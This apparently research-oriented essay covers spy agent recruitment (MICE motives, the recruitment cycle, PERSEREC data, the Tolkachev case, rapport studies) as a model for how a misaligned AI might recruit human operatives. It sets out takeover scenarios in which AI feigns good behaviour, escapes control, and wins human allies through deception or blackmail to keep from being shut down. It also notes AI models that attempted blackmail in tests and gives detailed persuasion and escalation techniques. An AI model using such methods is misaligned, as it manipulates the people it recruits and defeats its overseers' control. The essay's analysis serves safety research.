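# Spy recruitment and handling as a model for AI recruitment of human operatives

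## How spy services use human sources, and why AI risk research looks at them

Human-source intelligence (HUMINT) is information that a government gets from people, rather than from intercepted messages or satellite pictures. Some of it is collected openly, for instance in debriefings. The secret part is espionage, in which an intelligence service persuades someone with access to hidden information to pass it on, and both sides conceal the arrangement. Services also recruit people for other work, such as sabotage or secretly influencing a government's decisions.

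Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have a practical reason to look at this work. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would start out with no body and no legal standing. In some accounts of how it could do serious harm, it gets people to act for it. Intelligence services have long been getting people to act for a hidden party, and they have left a partial record of their methods.

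### Who does what

A case officer, or handler, is a professional employee of an intelligence service who recruits agents or directs their work. An agent, or source, is a person the service recruits to work for it in secret. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms and Definitions* (1989) defines an agent as someone who works under the direction of an intelligence organization but is not its officer or employee. So when an American official in Vienna collects documents from a Soviet colonel, the American is the case officer and the colonel is the agent. The former CIA officer Marc Polymeropoulos complains in Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* that films tend to get this wrong.

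Intelligence professionals have also used the word "agent" inconsistently. According to Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, officers of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime service that preceded the CIA, often used it for themselves as well as for their recruits. Many American writers now call the recruited person an "asset". Computer scientists use "agent", or "AI agent", for software that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps.

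An officer may deal with an agent through a cut-out, an intermediary who keeps two members of a network from knowing each other. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Activities, which investigated the American agencies in the 1970s, defined "cut-out" in its glossary as a CIA term for a person who conceals contact between members of a clandestine organization. If the police arrest an agent who has only ever met a cut-out, the agent can lead them only to the cut-out. This is a form of compartmentalization, which means limiting what each member knows so that one arrest exposes few others. Counterintelligence officers try to find, stop or exploit an opponent's agents. Sometimes they turn one into a double agent, who pretends to serve one service while its opponent controls him.

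Two broader terms are useful when the recruiter might not be a government. The principal is the party whose purposes the work serves. In ordinary espionage this is a state, which both the case officer and the agent serve. (Intelligence manuals use "principal agent" differently, to mean a recruited person who supervises other agents.) An operative is anyone who carries out tasks for a hidden principal, knowingly or not. A colonel who has agreed to spy is an operative, and so is a driver who delivers a sealed package for what he thinks is an ordinary business.

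### The recruitment cycle

Case officers learn their trade as a sequence of steps called the recruitment cycle. Burkett lists six: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and either passing the agent to another officer or ending the relationship. A CIA job notice describes a case officer's work as the first five.

Suppose a government wants to know the lowest price its neighbor will accept for natural gas. Analysts put the request in writing, and a case officer posted to the neighbor's capital as a trade official starts looking for someone who would know. At an energy conference she meets Daniel, an economist at the state gas company. Finding a possible source like this is called spotting, and at this stage she knows little more than his name and job title.

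Assessing means finding out whether Daniel can get the information and what sort of person he is. She learns that he drafts the pricing papers himself, that he does not gossip, and that he lost a promotion last year to the minister's nephew. Developing takes longer. Over several months of lunches, she helps him with a question about foreign universities for his daughter, and he gives her his opinion of the gas market. Later she asks for a copy of the company's internal telephone directory, and he brings it. Burkett describes the directory as the classic first request because, although it is nearly worthless, a person who has handed over one nonpublic document finds it easier to hand over another. The officer is still assessing him, since each small request also shows how he reacts to being asked.

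The officer recruits Daniel when she asks him to work for her government in secret and he agrees. During handling, she trains him to do this safely, tells him which papers matter, and questions him about what he brings. After three years, her posting ends. A colleague takes over, or the service lets Daniel go if he has moved to a department with no access to anything of interest.

The last step can undo the others, though it looks administrative. Polymeropoulos recalls an agent telling him, "really I am spying for you, not the US government", and writes that agents often have second thoughts when the officer who recruited them leaves. In such cases, the agent's relationship is largely with the officer rather than the service.

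Real cases do not always follow this order. Some agents are walk-ins, who volunteer before anyone has spotted them. In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered names for $50,000. According to Burkett, he intended to do this only once. The KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, Victor Cherkashin, paid him and then worked to win his confidence, so most of the developing came after the first betrayal. Ames went on spying for nine years.

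The six steps look neat, but that doesn't mean anyone has tested them as a procedure. The wartime OSS gave recruitment and handling only two of the 50 blocks of instruction in its advanced school. Decades later, by Burkett's account, instructors asked why officers should always bring food and drink to a meeting would probably have said that they had been taught that way. The cycle describes well what case officers do, but it is much weaker evidence about which parts of it cause an agent to say yes.

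### The insider and the hired hand

The service will spend months taking Daniel to lunch because he already has a job drafting those papers. Few other people do that work, and the service cannot put one of its own employees in his position. Agents with access have to keep doing their ordinary jobs well for as long as they spy, because everything they deliver comes from those jobs. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and won awards for her official work during that time.

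A person who takes money to photograph a gate or set fire to a warehouse has no secrets to offer, and thousands of others could do the same job. Whoever hires him therefore has little reason to win his loyalty and may be willing to accept his arrest. Untrained people whom a spy service hires for such jobs, usually online and for little money, are called low-level or disposable agents.

Spy services have long needed both insiders and people who do small supporting tasks. The OSS instructions that Burkett reprints list insiders and specialists as potential recruits, along with couriers, cut-outs and people willing to lend a postal address. They also put quality first, on the ground that one bad agent endangers a whole organization. That advice applies less strongly to someone who does one errand and knows nobody in the organization than to an insider who will meet an officer for years.

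This difference matters a great deal for AI recruitment. Hiring someone for an errand may take little more than money and a believable reason for it, while recruiting an insider may take something a machine does not have. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, predicts that AI systems will hold hundreds of long conversations at once to build rapport and trust with possible agents. A few pages later, it describes persuading someone to betray their country as a psychological process "that an algorithm cannot perform". It is hard to see how both claims could be right without qualification. Both are expert judgment, based on unclassified research and on workshops with former intelligence practitioners and people from the AI industry.

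### What an AI system might need people for

The threat model is that a system that acts only through computers may need people for things computers cannot do. It may need access to sensitive networks, some of which are "air-gapped", meaning physically disconnected from the internet. SCSP argues that a human insider is often the only way into such networks, which is why even a technically powerful spy service still wants agents. The system may also need people to do physical work, such as moving or assembling equipment, or to provide a legal identity, since a lease or a bank account generally requires a person or a company that answers to people. Finally, it may need a respectable person to act as cover and discourage questions. Spy services need cover too, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Activities recorded the term "notionals" for companies that existed only on paper and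 posed as the employers of intelligence personnel.

The idea is fairly recent, and its best-known early version appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage wrote in a review of the book that earlier writing on long-term AI risk had mostly been confined to conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. Bostrom described a set of "cognitive superpowers" that a very advanced AI might have, including the ability to manipulate people. The 2014 reading guide *Superintelligence 8* explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. The guide also sets out the stages of Bostrom's takeover scenario. Researchers build an AI that becomes good at improving itself, and the AI then drives its own improvement. Next, it prepares covertly by making long-term plans, pretending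 to be well-behaved and escaping human control if it has to. It acts openly only after this preparation.

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, assumes AI systems about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer, without superhuman abilities, arriving around 2036. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on the estimates he uses, the computers that trained the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. To guard against people switching off their servers, the AI systems could find human allies to rent servers and buy property on their behalf. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities could find it very hard to notice or respond to the danger. Karnofsky suggests that the systems might win these allies by deception, blackmail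 and other threats, or by sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs were in charge.

Karnofsky assumes in the essay that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. He leaves the reasons for another time, so his argument covers only how they could succeed. He calls his account of how they would avoid shutdown speculative. He also mentions remotely operated robots as another way to act in the physical world, and if robots became common, AI systems would need less human help. The recruiting step does not depend on there being hundreds of millions of AI copies, since even a single AI agent that wanted to keep a server running could use a person with a credit card.

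### Three ways AI can enter recruitment

Discussions of AI and espionage often run together situations that have different principals.

A spy service can use AI as a tool. SCSP illustrates this with a fictional day in 2028, written by a language model at its request. A program called MARA flags a foreign researcher who seems frustrated and isolated. Once a case officer gives permission, the program talks to him under a false identity on a technical message board. After about a week, when he shows interest, the officer takes over and arranges to meet him in person. In this scenario the AI still acts for a state, and SCSP wants an accountable human to make the final decision to recruit.

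A criminal can also use AI as a tool. For example, a fraud ring might have a chatbot write to job seekers and persuade them to move stolen money through their own accounts. The ring is the principal in this case, so police who catch its members have caught the people who wanted the crime.

Bostrom and Karnofsky had in mind an AI system that recruits people for its own ends. Its developers and users do not want it to do this. No officer reviews the approach before the system makes it, and investigators who work up from the arrested operatives will not find a person who gave the order.

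All of these cases could look identical to the operative, down to the wording of the messages and the way the money arrives, but they are evidence of very different things. If a criminal gets a chatbot to persuade somebody, that is evidence of how well AI can persuade. It is almost no evidence of whether an AI system would set out to recruit people unprompted. An experiment in which researchers instruct a model to hire someone is also a case of tool use, with the researchers as principal. Some cases fall in between. For example, a user might give an AI agent a harmless goal, and the agent might deceive a stranger to reach it without anyone having asked it to.

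### Gaps in the record

Any comparison with espionage has to rest on public cases, and most of those are known because the spy was caught. Burkett cites a study of 104 Americans who spied between 1947 and 1989, all of whom had been caught. Most gave money as their only or main motive. The way the sample was formed may well skew that result, because money leaves traces. Ames, on a salary below $70,000, paid cash for a house costing more than $500,000 and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work. A spy who took no money and lived quietly would have been less likely to be caught and included in the study.

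The public learns of the successes through other sources, which the services help to shape. After the Soviet authorities caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence colonel who had spied for the CIA and Britain's MI6, a book called *The Penkovsky Papers* was published as his diary. The CIA had secretly arranged its publication and passed most of the profits to his family. Friendly authors also leave things out. Moses (1983) writes in the preface to *Clandestine Service of CIA* that the monograph avoids sensitive information. Memoirs by former officers may be sincere, but they aren't neutral. Polymeropoulos, for example, calls agents the real heroes of espionage and says they choose to spy for "the good guys". Governments have usually denied everything. Senator Charles Mathias wrote in the 1976 report of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Activities that all nations had disavowed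 the acts of their intelligence agents abroad when these came to light.

These distortions do not cancel out. Arrest records make agents look careless and networks fragile, while approved success stories make case officers look wise and their agents devoted. Even people with privileged access may not be able to tell how well any of it works. After more than a year of investigation, Mathias reported "very few solid indicators" of how useful the mass of American intelligence was. Approaches that the target turned down and never reported leave the least trace, so public material gives almost no basis for estimating how often recruitment succeeds.

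## Why people agree to spy: money, ideology, coercion and ego

Intelligence officers usually group the reasons for spying under the acronym MICE: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, trace the list to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States in 1979, though they think the idea was probably popular before then. David Charney, a psychiatrist who has interviewed imprisoned spies, and John Irvin, a former CIA case officer, don't regard MICE as science, because it came from common sense and nobody had tested it. It is still a reasonable starting point, because a service that pays an agent has a different kind of control over him from one that threatens him, and tends to lose him in a different way.

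### Money

The wartime OSS told its officers, in capital letters, not to try to buy people. According to Burkett, that advice had lost much of its influence by the Cold War, and money was the motive a case officer was most likely to think of.

John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who worked with coded communications, shows how much the Soviet Union could get by paying a spy. He had superb access and sold Moscow cryptographic material for nearly two decades. He also recruited his brother Arthur, his son Michael and a Navy friend, Jerry Whitworth. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) counts him among only four American spies known to have made a million dollars or more.

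The money did not keep Walker's family quiet. His wife Barbara knew about the spying for years and had gone with him to dead drops, hidden places where spies leave material for someone else to collect. After their divorce, she told the FBI, which arrested him in May 1985. The following year the Pentagon set up a research body, now called the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), to study why people with access betray secrets.

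More often, money gives a spy away because he spends it, as Ames did. In their PERSEREC report *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) examined 84 Americans who had spied only or mainly for money. About half had bought things that seemed beyond their means, including 14 who bought new vehicles and six who bought homes. Handlers still try to get a new agent to accept money early, even if he claims not to care about it, because people come to depend on it. Herbig and Wiskoff counted 17 spies who admitted starting for some other reason and carrying on for the money.

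### Ideology

Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, took no salary from the Cubans. At her sentencing in 2002, she said she had "felt morally obligated to help the island defend itself" against American policy. She cost Cuba very little and had no unexplained wealth for a colleague to notice. Burkett writes that agents like her are the only ones most CIA recruiters truly respect, and that counterintelligence officers fear them more than agents who sell secrets.

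Her commitment to Cuba held until the Americans caught her. But an intelligence service can't produce ideological commitment when it needs an agent. The Soviet Union recruited five Cambridge students who believed in communism and later rose high in British government service. However, Charney and Irvin note that belief seems to have brought in fewer people as the Cold War went on, so the KGB had to look for other motives.

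The PERSEREC researchers replaced the term "ideology" with "divided loyalties" after their first report, in 1992. The newer term covers attachment to another country as well as to a political system. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, let an Israeli official photograph classified documents in his basement between 1979 and 1985. He took no money and told the judge he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. Herbig finds that such spies commonly describe what they did as helping someone, and play down the betrayal or leave it out.

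### Coercion

John Vassall was a clerk in the British naval attaché's office in Moscow in the mid-1950s. Soviet officers lured him to a party, photographed him there having sex with men, and threatened to expose him. Sex between men was then a crime in Britain, so Vassall would have risked prison as well as his job by going to his superiors. He passed naval documents to the KGB for about seven years, first in Moscow and later in London, until his arrest in 1962. He also accepted regular payments, so even this clear case of blackmail was partly about money.

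Coercion with a few photographs produced seven years of naval documents, but professionals distrust the method. Charney and Irvin call it the least reliable form of recruitment, because the agent wants to escape punishment rather than please his handler, and will probably do the minimum and get free as soon as he can. According to Burkett, CIA training actively discourages it. A coerced agent is often angry, and the case officer has to meet him in a foreign country, where both may be breaking the law and where the agent could double-cross or attack the officer.

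Burkett adds that the FBI and the police have regularly pressured informants by offering to overlook an offense in return for help. They are better placed to do this because they work on their own territory and can lawfully carry out the threat. A foreign service that exposes its agent loses him and gains nothing. Its hold also lasts only as long as he would rather spy than confess. He can stall, hand over poor or invented material, or confess to his own side, which may then run him as a double agent. Under the law, confessing would have had serious consequences for Vassall, and that probably did as much as the photographs to keep him spying.

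Few Americans appear to have spied under threat. In PERSEREC's final count, coercion was the only or main motive for five of the 68 spies who began before 1980, and for none of the 141 who began later. Herbig and Wiskoff describe one of the early cases, Svetlana Tumanova, whom the KGB forced to cooperate by threatening her relatives in the Soviet Union. Herbig writes that coercion declined because Moscow could no longer hold relatives hostage behind the Iron Curtain after 1989, and because the threat to reveal someone's homosexuality lost its power as Americans became more accepting of it.

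These numbers cannot show how often services try coercion, because they leave out everyone who refused. They also don't show whether coerced agents deliver worse material than paid ones. The belief that they do rests on officers' experience and on a good argument about incentives, which would apply to any blackmailer, including the AI models that have tried blackmail in safety tests.

### Ego

Ego is the vaguest of the four. Levchenko used it to mean a wish for challenge and adventure, while case officers now also use it for wounded pride and revenge. Charney and Irvin point out that everything except coercion could fall under ego, which makes the category nearly useless for telling spies apart. PERSEREC's 1992 report split it into disgruntlement, thrill-seeking or self-importance, and "ingratiation", the wish to please another person.

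Earl Pitts, a disgruntled FBI counterintelligence agent, offered his services to the KGB from the bureau's New York office in July 1987. Over five years he met his Soviet handler, Alexandr Karpov, at least nine times and passed documents that included a list of all the Soviet agents in the United States known to the FBI. He blamed the bureau, above all for transferring him to an expensive city where he could not live comfortably on his pay. In that explanation, resentment and the need for money are hard to separate. Pitts broke off contact when the Soviet Union collapsed. In the mid-1990s Karpov began working for the FBI and identified him, and a judge sentenced Pitts to 27 years in prison.

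A person who spies mainly for the thrill may be no use to anyone. Herbig and Wiskoff describe Christopher Cooke, an Air Force lieutenant who pestered the Soviet embassy in Washington for almost a year from June 1980. He brought classified information, but he mainly wanted the Soviets to use the drop sites he had picked and to call him "Scorpion". The embassy thought him a poor prospect and kept turning him away.

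### What the American cases show

PERSEREC has collected the fullest public data on why people spy. Its 2017 report covers 209 Americans who began spying, or trying to, between 1947 and 2015. Most were convicted. The rest include people against whom there was clear evidence but who defected, died or bargained for a lesser charge. The researchers used newspapers, books and other open sources, and several coders recorded the details using a common codebook.

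The coders recorded a sole motive if a person seemed to have only one, and ranked the motives if there were several. For Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who bought American defense secrets for China, they ranked money first, then divided loyalties, then thrills. Herbig says the ranking was subjective, because the coders had not interviewed anyone and spies tend to judge their past intentions generously once they are caught.

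The table gives the number of people with each motive, by the period in which they began.

| Motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, sole motive | 20 | 26 | 7 |
| Money, sole or main motive | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Money, any part | 41 | 58 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties, sole motive | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Divided loyalties, sole or main motive | 15 | 13 | 24 |
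| Divided loyalties, any part | 17 | 18 | 30 |

By any of these measures, money mattered less after 1990 than in the 1980s, and divided loyalties mattered more. The size of money's decline depends heavily on the measure. Of the 67 recent spies, only about one in ten spied purely for money, but money played some part for 37 (55%). A writer who quoted only one of these figures could argue either that money no longer matters or that it is still the main motive.

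People have often confused these measures, so the published percentages need careful reading. The summary of the 2017 report gives money as a motive for 28% of the recent group, but that figure is a share of motives, not of people. The 67 people had 134 motives between them, and 37 of those were money. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, had reported a more dramatic shift, with 57% of spies since 1990 acting solely from divided loyalties and 7% solely for money. But she adds that the 7% was one person, which implies a total of about 14. She was presumably counting only spies with a single motive, out of the 37 who had begun since 1990.

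The Washington Times (2008), citing the same report, said ideology or a foreign allegiance was the sole or main motive for 17 of 37 spies, and money for 10. Nine years later, with more cases in the group, money was ahead again, by 25 to 24. Burkett's claim that money motivated 47% and later 74% of spies seems to have the same problem. Those percentages match Herbig's 2008 figures for money as a sole motive, and they are far too high to be shares of all spies.

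Some of the shift also comes from a change in the kinds of cases in the database. In the first two periods, about 95% of the cases were classic espionage, which means passing protected defense information to a foreign government. After 1990 the share fell to 78%, because prosecutors were bringing more cases over leaks, export violations and unregistered work for foreign governments. Herbig lists this among her explanations, along with easier travel and communication and more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs.

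Money peaked as a motive in the 1980s because many of that decade's spies were young enlisted men who volunteered in the hope of quick cash and failed. In the 2002 data, money was among the motives of 34 of the 39 people whom the authorities stopped before they passed any information, compared with 70 of the 111 who did pass information. Much of the evidence that money makes people spy is therefore about amateurs whom no intelligence service had chosen.

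Volunteers outnumber recruits throughout. Of the 207 people whose start is known, 120 volunteered, family or friends recruited 30, and foreign intelligence services recruited 57. The services seem to have chosen well. In the 2002 data, all but one of their recruits succeeded in passing information, and 84% had relatives, friends or business abroad. These recruits' cases are much more informative than the volunteers' about what a recruiter can achieve, but there are few of them. The database does not include people whom services hire online for sabotage.

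Most spies made little or no money from spying. Among those whose payments are known, 35% of the earliest group received nothing, rising to 60% in the 1980s and 68% after 1990. About half of the unpaid spies had been caught before they could deliver, and only about a quarter had acted from belief or loyalty and had not asked for money, so the increase should not be read as a rise in idealism.

The rise in ingratiation, or wanting to please somebody, is the change that MICE describes least well. MICE has no letter for this motive, though one could squeeze it under ego. It played some part for 6 spies in the first period, 12 in the second and 22 in the third, which is a third of the recent group. Michael Walker told a court that he had spied "for the money and to please my father". Ruby Schuler, a secretary at a California defense contractor, let her lover James Harper into her boss's office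 to copy secret documents, which he sold to Polish intelligence. He had promised to look after her and marry her.

### How spies explain themselves

The US government set up Project Slammer to learn how spies thought. Thirty imprisoned spies agreed to hours of psychological testing and interviews, and the researchers also spoke to people who had known them. According to Charney and Irvin's summary of the April 1990 interim report, the spies thought they were special and deserved better than they had. They saw espionage as their only or easiest way out, and as a crime with no real victim. The excitement wore off and the stress grew, but by then they thought it too dangerous to stop. They did not consider themselves traitors, and they showed no remorse until after their arrest.

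A prisoner has good reason to say he had no choice, so that part of the report is weak evidence about what he believed at the time. A more reliable finding is that spies usually did not think of espionage until they already held a position of trust. Herbig and Wiskoff likewise conclude that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to betray them. If so, hiring checks will miss most future spies, and a recruiter does better to look for someone whose life has changed since they were hired.

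Charney argues that the decision to spy comes from "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". In his account, the betrayal restores the person's sense of worth for a while, but he then begins to feel regretful, trapped and lonely, and comes to depend on his handler. Charney divides this process into ten stages, from early sensitizing experiences through a crisis, recruitment and an active career to arrest and "brooding in jail". He thinks a spy might turn himself in at some of these stages if the authorities gave him a good enough reason.

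The theory explains why the same person can cite money, pride and resentment. Aldrich Ames told an interviewer that he had wanted the money to show that he was not a failure. But Charney based the theory on three men, Earl Pitts, Robert Hanssen and Brian Regan, whom he met as a psychiatrist on their defense teams. Charney and Irvin believe that his role made the men less guarded, but it may also have encouraged them to give him a sympathetic story.

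The PERSEREC files allow a rough check of Charney's theory. In the 2008 report, Herbig found that 57 of the 173 spies, or 33%, had gone through a crisis or major change such as a divorce, a death or a new relationship in the six to eight months before they tried to spy. The true figure could be higher, since the files often lack this detail. But there is no comparison with colleagues who held the same clearances, went through a divorce and did not spy, so the figure fits the theory but gives it little support. Looking for such crises also wouldn't identify spies in advance, because crises are common and spies are extremely rare.

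### Burkett's alternative to MICE

Burkett thinks MICE does harm because it teaches officers to look for weaknesses and to worry about how much "control" they have. An officer who decides an agent is in it for the money may treat a committed person as hired help. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, an operations officer after the Second World War, who had often seen American case officers cut off an agent's funds to discipline him. When this worked, it reduced the agent to "a mere pensioner", and his information often became unreliable.

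Burkett would replace MICE with six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's book *Influence* (1984), which his colleague Steve Kleinman arranged into the acronym RASCLS: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. People feel they must repay favors, so an officer who helps someone with a visa can more easily ask for something later. They defer to those who seem to have power and knowledge behind them. They value a chance more if it may soon disappear, and a recruiter can present spying as a brief opportunity to act on beliefs the person has already expressed. Once they have taken a small step, they want to act consistently with it, which is why a recruiter asks first for the telephone directory. They say yes more readily to people who resemble them and praise them. They also judge what is normal by what others do, though an agent can't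 see other agents and has to rely on what the officer tells him about them.

Experiments support this, but mostly for small requests. Burkett's example is a Boy Scout who asked Cialdini to buy a five-dollar circus ticket and, when he hesitated, offered him chocolate bars at a dollar each. Cialdini bought two, although he doesn't like chocolate. In follow-up experiments, people who had first heard a worse offer agreed to the smaller one more often than people who had heard only the smaller one. A person has little to lose by agreeing to such a request and can do so without much thought, whereas someone who agrees to spy could be killed for it and usually has weeks to think it over.

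Burkett gives one example with higher stakes. During the Korean War, Chinese interrogators got American prisoners to admit in writing that life in the United States was not perfect, then to expand on and defend what they had written. Some of the men later confessed on film to war crimes they had not committed, and for a time even believed they were guilty. This is better evidence that small commitments can lead to large ones. However, the men were prisoners who could not walk away, and the method did not work on all of them.

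For espionage itself, Burkett relies on reinterpreting old cases. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the CIA in Vienna in 1953, and the usual explanation is that he needed money to keep both a wife and a mistress. Burkett writes that Popov also spied because his case officer, George Kisevalter, reminded him of his older brother, who had opposed the Soviet regime. Burkett may well be right, but the case can't show which motive mattered more, because anyone who already knows that Popov agreed can explain his decision by liking as easily as by money. A test would compare the approaches officers made with the answers they got, including refusals. The services have those records, but Burkett cites no such comparison.

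MICE lists what a person might want, while RASCLS describes how an officer might bring him to agree. Most spies in the PERSEREC data made the first approach themselves, so an officer's skill cannot explain why they started, though it might explain why some went on for years. RASCLS also depends a good deal on the officer being there. Burkett writes that "the ultimate social proof is the presence of the case officer", who, by turning up, reminds the agent that he is doing the right thing and that an organization supports him.

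## From first contact to agreement, and what meeting in person adds

Ryan Hillsberg, who spent 13 years as a CIA officer, once took scuba diving lessons every Wednesday night because a man he hoped to recruit was devoted to his diving club. Hillsberg tells the story in SPYSCAPE's *Agent Handling 101*. SPYSCAPE sells spy-themed entertainment and offers him as a speaker, so the account is probably neater than what happened. It still shows how an officer gets from a first conversation to a proposal, and how much of that Hillsberg did in person.

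### A slow recruitment

The diving club gave Hillsberg a believable reason to talk to the man. He asked the man for help, which he recommends to anyone who wants to be liked, and steered the conversation by asking questions he already knew the answers to. Their first talk lasted 45 minutes. The two then began meeting for meals, and when the man complained about a bad day at work, Hillsberg could ask what had happened. He says this stage can take three months to two years.

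Secrecy tends to grow along with the favors. A man has little reason to hide a diving lesson, but if he has described his company's internal problems over dinner, he may prefer not to tell his boss about it. Hillsberg compares the eventual request to a marriage proposal, which most people make only when they expect a yes. Many officers told SPYSCAPE that they also make a formal payment, with a receipt, to remind the new agent that talking would now endanger him too.

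Candidates can drop out at any point because they turn out to have no useful access, lose interest in the friendship, or guess what is going on and report it. A refusal at the end harms the service most, since by then the officer has shown who she works for. If officers propose only when they are nearly sure the candidate will accept, even a very high acceptance rate would be weak evidence that the proposal itself was persuasive, because most of the people who would have refused had already dropped out in the months before.

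### Why services fear volunteers

A volunteer skips the months of assessment, so the service has to decide quickly whether he is genuine. In Moscow during the Cold War, the KGB ran "dangles", false volunteers whom it controlled. An American officer who responded to one exposed himself as a spy and revealed some of the CIA's methods, and the Soviet government could then expel him.

Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, spent more than a year trying to get the CIA to respond to him. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) describes his attempts using the CIA's own files. In January 1977, he left a note on the seat of a car with American plates at a gas station. By luck, the driver was the local CIA chief. Headquarters told the chief not to answer, because nobody knew who the man was or whether he had any secrets, and the new Secretary of State was about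 to visit. Tolkachev tried twice more in February. In May he banged on the chief's car, and the chief ignored him.

In December Tolkachev handed a letter to someone from another American car, this time with two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. Headquarters still refused, after having to bring two officers home from Moscow that year. In February 1978 Tolkachev said that he was afraid to put his identity on paper, and that the Americans were afraid to contact him without it.

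By then the Pentagon had told the CIA that it badly wanted this kind of information, and headquarters relented. On March 1 Tolkachev passed over 11 handwritten pages with his full name and address, and said he would give up if he got no answer this time. John Guilsher, a Russian-speaking case officer, telephoned him four days later. Headquarters still preferred to leave him instructions in a hidden package and have him reply by secret letter. The contents of three such letters convinced senior managers that he was genuine. Guilsher first met him on New Year's Day 1979, almost two years after the approach at the gas station, and they walked the freezing streets for 40 minutes.

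### What the meetings did

The CIA had largely confirmed who Tolkachev was before Guilsher shook his hand, although meetings are supposed to serve that purpose. A KGB plant could have turned up for a walk just as easily. The better test was to compare his reports with satellite pictures and intercepted communications, and in March 1979 a senior military reader reported that everything matched. A service can make that comparison without ever seeing the agent. Vetting is harder when a candidate has not yet handed anything over, because an officer then has to judge the person.

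Meetings also let an officer question an agent and collect his material. Tolkachev's meetings were short, and the questioning was mostly done in writing. He handed over film and long handwritten notes and took away written questions. In June 1980 he delivered almost 200 rolls of film at once. An agent could now send that much material electronically. He could also answer follow-up questions on a call, but only if he had somewhere private to talk. Tolkachev shared a two-room apartment with his wife and son, who knew nothing about his spying, and he could not even listen to the CIA's coded radio broadcasts there in the evenings.

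Case officers often say they need to see an agent's face to tell whether he is frightened or holding something back. In November 1983 Tolkachev seemed relaxed and happy to be back in touch. When CIA officers read the notes he had brought, they learned that in April his institute had investigated a possible leak about a system he had just reported on. He had expected arrest at any moment and had burned his spying equipment at a country house. His case officer had noticed nothing at the meeting, so the CIA learned of the danger only from the notes. One such failure doesn't prove that officers can't read people.

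There is better evidence that meetings calm agents. Tolkachev objected to dead drops in April 1979, partly because a CIA officer had to escape surveillance for a drop just as for a meeting, and partly because he worried that a stranger might find a package and trace it to him. He said he preferred meetings "psychologically", and the CIA agreed to rely on them. More than 20 followed over the next five years. Polymeropoulos gives other examples in Engelsberg Ideas. One agent told his case officer that he would think of him every day after returning to his own country, because the lives of his family and tribe were in the officer's hands. Another, from a country that did not allow religion, prayed with his officer. Some of this reassurance could be given by telephone, but more messages would probably not calm an agent who fears that messages will be intercepted.

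Meetings can also attach the agent to a particular officer. The former CIA officer James Lawler says many of his agents treated him as a therapist and went to great lengths to please him. Tolkachev, by contrast, accepted a new officer without hesitation in October 1980, though the CIA had worried about how he would take Guilsher's departure. He had reasons for spying before he met any case officer. The Soviet state had executed his wife's mother and sent her father to a labor camp, and he had read Solzhenitsyn. Personal loyalty probably matters more when an officer has talked someone into spying than when the person arrived determined to do it. Such loyalty can also form without a meeting, as it does in victims of online romance fraud.

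### Research on rapport and trust at a distance

Researchers rarely get to observe real handlers at work. *The Impact of Rapport on Intelligence Yield* (Nunan, Stanier and colleagues, 2022) analysed 105 recorded telephone calls between British police handlers and their informants. Handlers who built more rapport got more intelligence. Paying attention and keeping the conversation coordinated were both associated with a higher yield, but being positive was not. Rapport can therefore be of some help even when the two people don't meet in person. The study was correlational, though, and a talkative informant may make it easier for a handler to be attentive. The informants had also already agreed to help, so the study didn't test whether rapport over the phone helps to recruit them.

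*Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results* (Alison et al., 2013) studied 418 video-recorded police interviews with terrorism suspects who were later convicted. Suspects cooperated more and gave more useful information when interviewers respected their choices and showed empathy. They gave less when an interviewer was even slightly hostile. The interviews took place in custody, so the study doesn't compare in-person with remote contact.

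Direct comparisons of face-to-face and written communication have to come from experiments with much lower stakes. Economists and psychologists often use games in which each player earns more by cheating the group, but everyone does better if all cooperate. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled many such experiments. Letting players talk face to face raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, a very large effect, while written messages raised it by 0.46.

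Voice and video seem to close most of the gap between text and meeting in person. *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development* (Bos et al., 2002) compared groups of three who played a game of this kind in person, by video, by audio or by text. Text groups cooperated least. Video and audio groups cooperated nearly as much as the groups who met, but took longer to trust each other and were more vulnerable when somebody cheated.

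*All in Due Time* (Wilson, Straus and McEvily, 2006) followed 52 three-person teams for three weeks. Teams that communicated by computer started with less trust than teams that met in person, but ended with about the same amount. A recruiter who spends a year on someone may therefore lose less by writing instead of meeting than the short experiments suggest.

The largest gap appears when a stranger makes a request. In *Ask in Person* (2017), Roghanizad and Bohns had 45 people each ask ten strangers to fill in a survey, either in person or by email. In-person requests were 34 times as effective, although the people asking had expected no great difference. Many of the strangers may have taken the email for spam, and sending another thousand emails takes almost no effort. None of these experiments involved a request to risk prison, so they are a poor guide to whether a person would agree to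 spy.

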